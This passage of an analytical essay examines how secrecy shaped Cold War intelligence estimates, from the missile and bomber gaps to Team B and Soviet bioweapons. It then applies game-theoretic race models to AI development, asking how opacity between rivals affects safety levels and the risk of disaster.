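| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" | 75–125, possibly 200 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | Agreed with main estimate | Agreed with main estimate |
| Later count | 4 | | | |

The September figure of 10–25 is for that month, not for midsummer.

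### A spy plane, a satellite and a spy

The CIA's U-2 spy plane began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956 and photographed the ICBM test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, in August 1957. But it never covered most of the places where missiles might have been. President Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. On 1 May 1960, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 whose planned route included Plesetsk, in northern Russia, where it would probably have photographed the launch facilities that US intelligence agencies were looking for.

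CORONA, a reconnaissance satellite, returned its first film that August. According to Bird and Bird, this one mission produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. The pictures were less sharp, but coverage mattered more than detail because the Americans were trying to show that a large force didn't exist, which meant looking almost everywhere it could be.

In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told his American and British handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. The agencies didn't immediately believe it. In a footnote to the CIA's June estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), they mentioned secret reports that the Soviets were exaggerating each success to support a pretence of having "hundreds" of missiles, but they still estimated 50 to 100 launchers. They admitted they couldn't tell whether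 the lack of confirmed sites meant that Soviet secrecy was working or that there were few sites to find.

Satellite photographs from that summer showed that many suspected sites had no ICBMs and that others were still under construction. On 21 September, in the estimate NIE 11-8/1-61, the agencies cut their figure to between 10 and 25 launchers and predicted little growth over the following months. Only the Air Force dissented, insisting on about 50. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) contains the text of the estimate.

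### Why the counts differ

Documents give several figures for the Soviet force in 1961 because they count different things. The September estimate was a range, 10 to 25, because the evidence had gaps. For the low figure, the agencies assumed that Moscow could fire from the test range and one base, perhaps Plesetsk. For the high figure, they allowed for a few more bases that they hadn't detected.

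There were no such bases. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*, an interagency estimate from October 1963, concluded that the Soviet Union had deployed the SS-6 at only four launchers, all in one complex. It listed the launchers at Tyuratam separately. A CIA history also gives four as the actual number of launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961.

The best count for 1961 is four deployed launchers, or about six if the test range is included. The June 1961 estimate describes two large pads there, built for the early ICBM, which Moscow could also have used in a war. A count of missiles would be higher, because the agencies assumed that the Soviets kept about three missiles for every two launchers.

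The Soviet Union had 38 launchers by mid-1962 and 91 by mid-1963, according to the same CIA history. In September 1961 the agencies had forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963. Once they knew the current state of the Soviet programme, they could also predict its growth fairly well.

### Telling Khrushchev

American officials now had to decide whether to reveal what they knew. According to an account reproduced on the website Weapons and Warfare, telling Khrushchev that his bluff had failed could deflate him, but it might also alarm him into rushing to catch up, and it would show Moscow how good American intelligence had become.

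The news soon leaked. On 25 September the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to publicize the missile gap, wrote that the highest estimate of Soviet ICBMs had fallen from about 200 to well under 50. On 21 October the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, told business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, that even after a surprise attack the United States could do at least as much damage as the Soviet Union could by striking first, according to excerpts in Time. Real Time 1960s, a site that retells the news of the period, quotes his remark that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take Kremlin boasts at face value.

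President Kennedy had read the speech in advance. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), Gilpatric recalled that the speech was meant both to convince Moscow that the United States would resist any threat to Berlin and to persuade NATO allies to strengthen their conventional forces.

### What did Moscow gain over Berlin?

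Khrushchev's first deadline passed in 1959 without the treaty he had demanded, and NATO stayed united. He set another in June 1961. That August the East German government began building the Berlin Wall. In September the CIA's acting director, Cabell, reported in *Current Status of Soviet and Satellite Military Forces* that the Soviets were taking steps to display their military strength. The United States reinforced its Berlin garrison and called up about 150,000 reservists.

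Khrushchev withdrew the second deadline on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric's speech. The speech therefore can't have caused the retreat, although Alsop's leak may have contributed. The wall stopped East Germans from leaving through West Berlin, but the Western powers kept their troops in the city and their access to it, so Khrushchev's missile claims had not won him his main demand.

One reason may be that the Soviet claims did not fool Eisenhower. He had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the "bomber gap", an earlier overestimate of Soviet aircraft, and what he learned made him doubt the supposed missile gap too. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes this in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint. The claims had more effect on senators, journalists and Air Force officers, who could put pressure on the president but weren't negotiating with Khrushchev.

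The effect of the bluff is also hard to separate from that of real Soviet weapons. In September 1961, when the agencies cut their ICBM estimate, they still thought the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. It also had bombers and submarines that could attack the United States. Those forces gave Western governments good reason to be careful over Berlin even if they ignored Khrushchev's ICBM claims.

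The bluff may also have helped Moscow by hiding an early opportunity for an American surprise attack. The American Prospect (1994) published a record of a July 1961 meeting at which military and intelligence leaders showed Kennedy plans for a surprise nuclear attack. Some senior Air Force and CIA officials apparently thought the United States might have enough of a missile advantage for such an attack in late 1963. But the Soviet force in July 1961 was far weaker than they believed, so the United States may already have had that advantage. Kennedy might not have wanted to attack even if he had known this, since his administration used the better figures in a speech when he got them two months later.

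### How far did the gap drive the American build-up?

If the bluff made the United States build more missiles, it left the Soviet Union further behind. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the American government started or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programmes. In early 1961, before estimates of the Soviet missile force fell, Kennedy accelerated work on the submarine-launched Polaris missile and the new land-based Minuteman ICBM. The Air Force also dispersed its bombers and kept some in the air, which made them harder to destroy in a surprise attack.

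But the armed services had their own reasons for wanting more weapons. Gilpatric recalled that the Air Force first asked for several thousand Minutemen and later for 2,000, and that he and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, recommended 1,000. He thought the Air Force feared falling behind the Navy, which had Polaris. The services' estimates of the Soviet force also suited their interests. The Air Force gave the highest figures, which supported its case for more missiles and bombers, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest.

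The gap was also useful in elections. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions, accused Eisenhower's administration of underestimating the Soviet programme. He relied on Thomas Lanphier, who had Air Force contacts and worked for Convair, the maker of the Atlas ICBM. Kennedy then made the gap one of his main issues in the 1960 election. The Department of Defense's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981) describes contemporary press reports that credited the Soviets with hundreds of operational launchers and the United States with none.

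Some of the build-up would have happened anyway. In November 1957 the United States already planned to have 24 Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. It deployed its first ICBM unit in 1959, and by then it was probably already ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles.

The build-up didn't slow when the gap disappeared, which suggests that fear of a gap wasn't its only cause. In the speech that announced American superiority, Gilpatric also said that the government had accelerated Polaris deliveries and enlarged its capacity to produce Minutemen. The gap may still have mattered, because large programmes are hard to stop once Congress has paid for them. The services and politicians who wanted more weapons needed a threat to point to, and Soviet secrecy and boasting made the threat look larger. The bluff probably made the build-up faster and easier to fund, but it wasn't the main reason the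 United States wanted ICBMs.

Moscow later spent heavily to catch up. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* notes that American estimators in the 1960s failed to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. Some of that spending may count as a cost of the bluff, but only the part that went toward matching American missiles the bluff had helped to produce.

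### Did exposure lead to the missiles in Cuba?

In the spring of 1962, about half a year after Gilpatric's speech, Khrushchev decided to put medium-range missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union had few ICBMs but many medium-range missiles, which could reach much of the United States from Cuba. Khrushchev could hope to get some of the benefits of a large ICBM force without building it as long as Americans believed it existed, but once they stopped, he needed real missiles within range.

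The evidence for this link is circumstantial. Khrushchev had always known how few ICBMs he had, so exposure only changed what others believed and showed them that he could no longer pretend to have more. He also had a separate reason to act. The United States had sponsored an invasion of Cuba in April 1961, and, as Gilpatric recalled in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, American officials were still looking for ways to destabilize Fidel Castro's government. In his memoirs, Khrushchev mentioned both protecting Cuba and evening out the balance of power.

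Gilpatric regarded the missiles in Cuba as an important tactical step that would complicate American policy in NATO and over Berlin, but not as a major strategic move. If Khrushchev wanted them partly for bargaining, it is more plausible that the exposure of Soviet weakness influenced him, since the speech had just taken away his earlier source of leverage. Exposure probably made the Cuban plan more attractive, but the weakness of the Soviet ICBM force itself and the threat to Castro could have led to the plan without any speech.

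Moscow tried to keep the Cuban missiles secret until they were ready, but U-2 photographs revealed the sites in October 1962. Khrushchev agreed to remove them in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a private assurance that American Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey. Washington gave up fairly little with the second concession, because according to Gilpatric the Pentagon had decided months earlier to remove the Jupiters. Even so, Khrushchev gained more from the missiles in Cuba, after the Americans had discovered them, than he had from claiming missiles he did not have.

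### Why the leverage ran out

A weak state can lose its leverage well before the leader learns the whole truth. In the example of the two states dividing 100, the weak state's share falls from 50 to 20 as soon as the leader puts the chance that it is strong below 60%. Such estimates can also fall abruptly, as when the American estimate of Soviet launchers dropped from 50–100 to 10–25 between 7 June and 21 September 1961.

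Successful secrecy also gives the rival a reason to invest in better intelligence. As Khrushchev's claims became more alarming, the Americans had more reason to check them. Eisenhower approved the CIA's satellite programme in February 1958, four months after Sputnik, and political pressure over the missile gap later persuaded him to resume the U-2 flights.

A trailing state that expects exposure should therefore try to settle quickly, because a signed agreement can remain in force after the rival learns the truth. A leading state that expects better information has a reason to stall. Khrushchev's six-month deadline over Berlin was consistent with this reasoning, but he let it pass. Without an agreement, the trailing state has to become strong before its rival finds out that it is weak. The Soviet Union had 91 ICBM launchers by mid-1963, but the Americans had discovered the bluff nearly two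 years earlier.

### How a bluff differs from silence

Khrushchev could easily make his claims whether or not he had the missiles, and a rival should learn little from claims like that. His were more convincing because the Soviet Union really had tested missiles and launched Sputnik, which only a state with a working rocket could do. The tests and the launch proved that it could build an ICBM, and Khrushchev's boasts encouraged people to assume that it was building hundreds.

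Soviet silence might have produced much of the same effect. In a 1968 paper in the CIA's history of the episode, the analyst Howard Stoertz listed several influences on the high estimates, including Sputnik, earlier Soviet progress with shorter-range missiles, and the belief that ICBMs were very valuable to Soviet strategy. None of these depended on a claim of mass production. The Army and Navy heard the same claims as the Air Force but produced much lower estimates.

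Khrushchev's boasts hurt the Soviet Union in ways that silence would not have. American politicians could quote them when they asked for more missiles, and Gilpatric had a public claim to refute.

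## How secrecy shapes intelligence estimates

American analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force partly because they thought overestimating was safer. Raymond Garthoff explains in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that an underestimate could bring disaster, while analysts believed an overestimate would only mean paying for too much insurance. Nobody asked directly whether the United States should prepare for the likeliest threat or the most dangerous one. Garthoff thinks that was for policymakers to decide, but analysts sometimes decided it for them by leaning towards the worst plausible case.

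### Why a careful analyst leans high

Suppose a government must choose one figure for its rival's strength and plan around it. Every unit by which the figure is too low costs *r*, and every unit by which it is too high costs 1. Let *F*(*q*) be the probability, given what the analyst believes, that the rival's strength is no greater than *q*. Raising the figure slightly above *q* saves *r* per unit if the rival is stronger than *q* and wastes 1 per unit if it isn't. The government should keep raising the figure until the expected saving equals the expected waste:

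*r*(1 − *F*(*q*)) = *F*(*q*), so *F*(*q*) = *r*/(1 + *r*).

If underestimating a rival does *r* times as much harm as overestimating it by the same amount, the best planning figure is the *r*/(1 + *r*) quantile of the analyst's beliefs. This is the median when the two errors are equally harmful. If underestimating is nine times as harmful, it is the 90th percentile, a level the analyst thinks the rival has a 10% chance of exceeding.

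Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts believe a rival is 9 months behind and that their errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). A stronger rival means a smaller gap, so at *r* = 9 the government should plan for a gap 1.28 standard deviations below 9 months.

| Standard deviation of the estimate | Gap to plan for if *r* = 3 | Gap to plan for if *r* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 7.7 months | 6.4 months |
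| 4 months | 6.3 months | 3.9 months |
| 6 months | 5.0 months | 1.3 months |
| 8 months | 3.6 months | Rival 1.3 months ahead |

If tighter secrecy raises the standard deviation from 2 months to 6, the gap that matters for policy shrinks from 6.4 months to 1.3 at *r* = 9, even though the rival has made no progress and the analysts' central guess is still 9 months.

Under the same rule, secrecy can also make the rival look weaker. If overestimating the rival does three times as much harm as underestimating it, a standard deviation of 6 months means planning for a gap of about 13 months.

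Getting *r* right therefore matters, and people disagree about how to do it. Garthoff complains that analysts treated the Soviet threat as fixed, when American reactions to their estimates could change it. If an overestimate leads the rival to build more weapons, it does more harm than paying for insurance would, and *r* should be lower. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) disputes the idea that arms races work by action and reaction. If it is right, overestimates are less harmful and estimating high is easier to defend.

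Governments can also subtract the safety margin twice. If an analyst reports the 1.3-month gap, which already includes the margin, as a best guess, and a planner subtracts the margin again, the government will prepare for a rival 6.4 months ahead. The same mistake could affect estimates of Chinese AI, since some advisers already recommend planning for bad cases. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) argues that because nobody knows how AI will develop, American leaders should be ready for disruptive events whether or not they expect them.

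### Other reasons estimates run high

Forecasts that are plausible individually can add up to an implausible total. By 1982, according to Garthoff, CIA analysts had noticed that official forecasts of Soviet strategic forces were consistently too high, even though the forecast for each weapon seemed plausible. Together, the forecasts implied a massive and very unlikely rise in Soviet spending. For example, if a state had ten independent weapons programmes, each expected to produce 100 weapons with a standard deviation of 30, the 90th percentile for each programme would be about 138, and the ten would add up to 1,384. But the 90th percentile for the total would be only 1,122, and the chance of reaching 1,384 would be about one in 40,000. By 1986 the CIA had a method for correcting the totals, but its proposal to explain the problem in a footnote to that year's estimate failed.

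Analysts who can't see how large a rival's forces are may also estimate their size from the rival's capacity. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 men, when the American estimate was 4,325,000. The CIA pressed the American military services to justify their figures, and in many cases they couldn't. That May the agencies accepted Khrushchev's number as "substantially correct". They had probably been right that the Soviet army had about 175 divisions, but had assumed that these averaged 70% of full strength, when the real average was about half that. Khrushchev was exaggerating his missile force at the time, so a leader's bluff about one capability doesn't show that his other claims are false.

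During the missile gap debate, the armed services had budgets at stake, and analysts could also read silence as concealment. The Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, Army and Navy correctly attributed the pause to technical trouble, while the Air Force thought the missile worked and Moscow was already deploying it. If an analyst treats tests as evidence of progress and a pause in testing as evidence that the missile works, neither can lower the estimate.

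### The bomber gap

In 1954 American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959, which was nearly right. A Soviet trick then made the forecasts less accurate. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* describes a 1955 air show at which the same ten Bison bombers, probably all that existed, apparently flew past in different formations, so observers thought they had seen at least 20. After allowing for aircraft under repair, analysts inferred a fleet of up to 40.

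In March 1956 the agencies forecast that by mid-1959 the Soviet Union would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears, a propeller-driven heavy bomber. They admitted that they lacked the intelligence to forecast with confidence, and relied partly on what Soviet industry could produce and what they thought Soviet leaders would need. The forecasts soon fell. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son, compares the 1957 estimate of 250 to 450 heavy bombers and tankers for 1959 with the 1958 estimate of 100 to 150. Garthoff writes that the Soviet Union never had more than 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 that it used as tankers.

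The air show strengthened the campaign for more American bombers but didn't start it. Arms Control Wonk (2012) traces warnings of a bomber gap back to 1948, when a presidential commission asked for 120 more bombers than President Truman thought advisable. In July 1956, U-2 photographs of nine Soviet long-range bomber bases showed no Bisons. The White House used this evidence to refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s. The public argument lasted longer because the government was protecting its source. The mistake gave the Air Force a stronger case for a year or two, but better intelligence limited what it could get.

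### The Tallinn line

In 1964 an American satellite photographed a missile site under construction at Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia. Some American officials thought that this and similar sites, which became known as the Tallinn line, were defenses against ballistic missiles. The sites were actually for the SA-5, a missile designed to shoot down aircraft.

Part of the problem was that the Americans didn't understand why Moscow would spend so much on air defenses that American strategic bombers could get past, so some Air Force and Pentagon analysts concluded that the SA-5 must have another purpose. But Moscow also worried about the other air forces stationed around its borders. From 1945 to the early 1960s, the Soviet Union spent more on air defense than on strategic offensive forces, according to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022).

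In *'Foretesting' ABM Systems*, an article in the CIA's journal, Stevens warned against similar reasoning about a Soviet radar. A colleague had invented an antimissile system that would fit the evidence, calculated that it would work, and then assumed that the Soviets were pursuing it. In the late 1960s, official estimates raised the possibility of up to 7,000 Soviet antimissile launchers. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and a later protocol limited each side to 100.

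The Tallinn mistake probably strengthened the American case for putting several independently aimed warheads (MIRVs) on each missile to overwhelm a shield, but the United States had enough other reasons to build them. Alert 5's *How the S-200 lead Americans to arm ICBMs with MIRV warheads* (2019) blames the mistake for the decision, but CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* shows that Air Force work on getting missiles past defenses was already accelerating in 1961. The Soviet Union was also building a real antimissile system around Moscow. MIRVs were useful even without a shield to defeat, because they let the United States add warheads without adding missiles. In 1980, eight years after the treaty, it had 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000.

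The mistake also affected American war plans. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Targeting Missile Defense Systems*, one plan assigned about 130 nuclear warheads to Soviet missile defenses, and American missiles would have hit the early-warning radars and the Tallinn sites first. Some of the sites might have been targets anyway, since they also threatened American bombers.

### The MiG-25

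The MiG-25, a Soviet interceptor that entered service in 1970, could fly at 2.83 times the speed of sound. Its capabilities gave the American defense establishment a sense of urgency, Prichard writes in *National Museum of the U.S. Air Force Debuts Two New Special Exhibits*. In 1976 the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko defected to Japan in a MiG-25. Experts found that it had a simple design, with vacuum-tube electronics, two huge engines and little titanium, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Mikoyan-Gurevich MiG-25*. The National Interest's *A Russian Pilot Defected with a MiG-25 Foxbat Fighter Jet* (2024) reports that the engineers who studied the plane concluded that the West had vastly overestimated its performance. Although fast, it was clumsy at lower altitudes.

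The defense site 19FortyFive claims that the Pentagon designed parts of the F-15 fighter specifically because of the MiG-25. That may be true of some features, but fear of the MiG-25 probably didn't start the program, because the Air Force had begun planning a new fighter in 1965, two years before the Soviet Union first showed the plane in public. If that fear did raise the F-15's requirements, the Soviet Union ended up facing a better fighter because the United States believed the MiG-25 had abilities it lacked.

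### When Washington guessed too low

The American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1974 that Washington had repeatedly underestimated Soviet missile deployments in the 1960s. Garthoff's figures for ICBM launchers support this claim. Gray (1982) reports in *Understanding the Arms Race* that Wohlstetter also thought the term "arms race" misled as much as it informed.

| Year of estimate | Date forecast | Forecast | Actual |
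|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Mid-1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| 1964 | Mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | Mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| 1966 | Mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

By then American analysts generally estimated the number of existing Soviet launchers accurately, but they misjudged Soviet plans. They assumed that Moscow wanted only "a satisfactory deterrent" and wouldn't try to match the American force. Garthoff finds this assumption hard to understand, because the United States also wanted a deterrent and had already chosen to build more than 1,000 ICBMs. Even the Air Force, which usually gave the highest figures, forecast only 600 to 900 Soviet ICBMs for 1970 in its 1964 dissent, so its interest in a large threat didn't always lead it to overestimate.

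Garthoff treats these years as an exception to a general pattern of overestimation. The exception matters because the Soviet Union was catching up fastest then. It added 1,050 missiles and bombers between 1968 and 1972 and passed the United States in ICBMs in 1969. The United States had stopped adding to its own total in 1967. Low forecasts of Soviet forces may have made the decision to stop easier, but Garthoff thinks the main reason was the switch to MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads. It is therefore unclear how much the Soviet Union gained from being underestimated.

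### Team B

Because the forecasts had been low, people were more worried about the Soviet build-up once they saw its size. By the mid-1970s, hard-line members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the official estimates were complacent and wanted an outside panel to write its own from the same evidence. The CIA's director, William Colby, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. The panel became known as Team B.

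Team B warned that within ten years the Soviet Union might expect to have enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. Garthoff judges that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. Team B forecast 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, when the real number was 235. It described a relentless military build-up just after Soviet leaders had cut the growth of military spending. It also had no evidence that Moscow could find submarines without sound, but treated that lack of evidence as a reason for concern, and the threat never appeared.

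Defenders of the hard-line view thought the official analysts had asked too narrow a question. A critique published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2025) in its archive series faults them for concentrating on the danger of nuclear war and ignoring how Moscow could use its nuclear forces to coerce other countries. Steven Rosen, a political scientist who commented on Garthoff's paper, thought Team B had usefully forced analysts to recognize that Soviet leaders saw nuclear weapons differently and valued superiority. This is a good argument for inviting a second opinion, but it doesn't make Team B's forecasts any better.

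According to Garthoff, Team B had little direct influence. The official estimates also came to overstate the accuracy of Soviet missiles, but mainly because tests in 1977 and 1978 went better than expected. The 1978 estimate was that American land-based missiles would be vulnerable to a surprise attack by 1980–81. A later estimate moved the date to the early 1990s. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) identifies this growing sense of vulnerability as one of the main developments behind a dangerous new phase of the arms race.

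### A programme that stayed hidden

The Soviet biological weapons programme was a strength that Moscow managed to hide. The United States announced in 1969 that it was ending its own offensive programme. Leitenberg (2014) explains in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their own programme at the end of 1971, months before signing the treaty that banned such weapons. Britain had proposed on-site inspections, but Washington and Moscow left them out of the treaty.

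The Soviet biological weapons programme had 40 to 50 facilities, many under a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. A review of Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, puts the programme's staff at 65,000. Some plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

American analysts had known about some of the Soviet Union's biological weapons research for decades. The 1956 estimate that forecast 700 heavy bombers also mentioned Soviet work on anthrax and plague. But the analysts didn't know the scale of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its main laboratories, defected to Britain in 1989 and said it was ten times larger than Western experts had thought, according to CounterVortex's *Biopreparat*.

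Secrecy let Moscow expand the programme for almost two decades without an American response in kind. But the weapons couldn't deter anyone who didn't know about them. They also couldn't reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, so they did little to change the nuclear balance. After the defection, American and British officials pressed Moscow to close the programme as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev kept denying that it existed, even though he needed Western goodwill. When Leitenberg wrote in 2014, three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and Washington still questioned whether Russia was complying with the treaty.

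The United States had also tried deception. After November 1969, it used a double agent to tell Moscow that it still had a secret offensive programme, and it kept this up until 1971. Leitenberg interviewed Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the false reports had not influenced the Soviet decision to expand, though they might seem likely to have provoked it.

### What determines the direction of the error

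In the 1950s American analysts forecast far too many Soviet heavy bombers and too few jet medium bombers, although Moscow kept both forces secret. They expected the number of medium bombers to level off at about 700 by 1958, but by 1960 the Soviet Union had more than twice that many. They made the same mistake with missiles. In 1960, when they were still overestimating ICBMs, they expected about 250 launchers for shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe and Asia, but the force eventually reached 709.

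Where secrecy left analysts without evidence, they relied on American priorities. They assumed that Moscow cared most about striking the United States, when it was at least as worried about the forces around its borders. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) describes how James Schlesinger, later the American defense secretary, criticized analysts for ignoring such differences in priorities. He thought an "underlying Pearl Harbor complex" had driven the United States to close gaps that didn't exist. In terms of the quantile rule, the memory of one surprise attack had raised *r* for a particular kind of threat.

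Whether the leader overestimates or underestimates its rival also depends on what it can glimpse. Analysts extrapolated from alarming sights such as ten bombers at an air show, a construction site or a very fast plane, but had much less to extrapolate from when biological laboratories looked civilian.

A trailing state that fears an immediate attack may want the leader to overestimate it, if the leader is an opportunist who would be deterred by strength. If it mainly needs time to catch up, it is better off being underestimated, because the leader then has less reason to respond. But once the leader knows about a programme and fears it, hiding the programme's size makes the leader plan for a larger one. To be underestimated, the trailing state has to hide the programme's existence or convince the leader that its aims are modest.

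## Whether a leader races harder when it cannot see its rival

Whether secrecy makes a leader race harder depends on how far behind its rival is. A leader that knows its rival is far behind can slow down. Without that knowledge, it may plan for a stronger rival than it really has, and spend more, launch sooner or skip safety work. But when the rival is just behind, seeing it gives the leader a strong reason to hurry, so secrecy may keep the leader from speeding up.

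As a recent example of this hurry, Ding cites OpenAI's report that it launched a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

Some experimental evidence suggests that leaders relax. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and let them see each other's moves. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more but raised their chance of a setback at the end. Across 338 participants, players tended to choose unsafe development less often when ahead and more often when behind. This finding is tentative because it came from an exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed,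 and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. Players responded more reliably to their opponent's previous move than to their position in the race. They could also see the gap at all times, so the experiment did not test what a leader assumes about a gap it can't see.

### When more information raises the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which teams can go faster by being less careful. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its performance is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest performance builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

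A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if a rival wins safely. The parameter η is enmity, and at η = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, the more capable team usually wins whatever it does about safety, but when μ is small, a less capable team can compensate by cutting corners on safety.

The danger depends on what the teams know. With no information, they don't even know their own capability. With private information, each knows only its own. With public information, each knows both. For two teams, the equilibrium safety levels (with a maximum of 1) are:

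- No information: both teams choose μ/2η.
- Private information: a team with capability *x* chooses *x*/(1 + η).
- Public information: a leader that is ahead by Δ chooses Δ/η.

The table shows the resulting probability of disaster at η = 0.9, computed from the paper's formulas.

| μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
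| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

A team suffers from its own low safety only if it wins. A team that knows it is weak rarely wins, so it risks little by cutting corners. A team that doesn't know its own capability has an even chance of winning, so it is more careful. The race is therefore safest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals'.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information raises the danger, but their results qualify this. The race is always safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, but that is hardly an option for a state that has already built a large programme. A state deciding whether to be opaque is choosing between something like private and public information, and either can be more dangerous. With private information, the winner takes a big risk only if both teams are weak, and as μ rises, the chance of that falls with the square of μ. With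 public information, the leader takes a big risk whenever its rival is close, and the chance of that falls only in proportion to μ. Public information is therefore worse when capability matters most, as in the bottom row. When both μ and enmity are low, public information can be safer than private.

### How much a small lead matters

The model also assumes that the team with the best performance always wins. In real research, a weaker laboratory sometimes gets lucky. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model, made the players two states, and added luck. If the states' performance levels are *k*₁ and *k*₂, state 1 wins with probability

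*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)).

The parameter *m* measures decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning regardless of performance. A performance lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time at *m* = 1 and 95% of the time at *m* = 6. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the earlier model.

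In the simulation with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, private information is riskier than public information when *m* is below about 6, and public information is riskier above that. As the race becomes less decisive, two close rivals that can see each other gain much less from cutting corners, so both quickly become more careful. With private information, much of the danger comes from weak states that take big risks, and luck lets these states win more often when the race is less decisive.

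The number 6 shouldn't be applied to other races. As the middle row of the table shows, private and public information are almost equally risky at these values of μ and η when the race is fully decisive, meaning the better performer always wins, so the difference above *m* = 6 eventually disappears again. In a fully decisive race, private information is still slightly riskier at μ = 1, while public information is about twice as risky at μ = 3.

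The private case also doesn't capture the intelligence failures of the Cold War, when American analysts overestimated the Soviet arsenal and planned for hundreds of missiles. In the model, a state that can't see its rival's capability still knows the true range from which that capability was randomly drawn, so states don't overestimate their rivals on average.

### What the trailing state gets

Most of these results concern the probability of a disaster that would hurt both states. A trailing state also cares about winning and about how bad losing would be.

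The fully decisive race with public information is simple enough to work out by hand. The trailing state can try to win by choosing less safety than the leader. It won't go below 1 − η times the leader's safety level, because at that point winning a dangerous race is worth no more than letting the leader win. To stay ahead of a rival that is willing to go that low, the leader can't choose a safety level above Δ/η. The leader therefore chooses min(1, Δ/η) and wins. The trailing state gets 1 − η if the leader's technology works, so its expected payoff is

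(1 − η) · min(1, Δ/η).

Suppose η = 0.9. If the gap is 0.1, the leader's safety level is only 0.11, and the trailing state's payoff is 0.011. If the gap is 0.9, the leader can be completely safe, and the trailing state's payoff is 0.1, nine times as much. The trailing state does better when both sides know it is far behind, because the leader then has no reason to take risks that endanger them both.

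That comparison uses two different gaps. To judge the effect of opacity, we should keep the gap the same and change only what the leader knows. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.2. If it can't see its rival, it chooses a safety level of 1.2/1.9, or about 0.63, whatever the gap is.

| | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety if capabilities are private | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Leader's safety if capabilities are public | 0.11 | 1 |
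| Trailing state's payoff if capabilities are private | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Trailing state's payoff if capabilities are public | 0.011 | 0.100 |

Opacity helps the trailing state if its capability is more than 1/(1 + η) times the leader's, which is 53% here, and hurts it if its capability is below that threshold.

If the leader relies on worst-case estimates, opacity is even worse for a rival that is far behind. A leader that planned for a gap of 0.1 when the real gap was 0.9 would choose a safety level of 0.11, and the trailing state's payoff would be 0.011 instead of 0.1.

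How much the trailing state gains from reassuring the leader depends on enmity (η). If η = 1, it gets nothing from a safe victory by the leader, so it has no reason to reassure the leader. If η = 0.5, such a victory is worth half as much as winning, so reassurance becomes valuable. In a less decisive race, where luck plays a role, a leader that spends more on safety is also easier to beat, so a distant rival has a second reason to want a relaxed leader.

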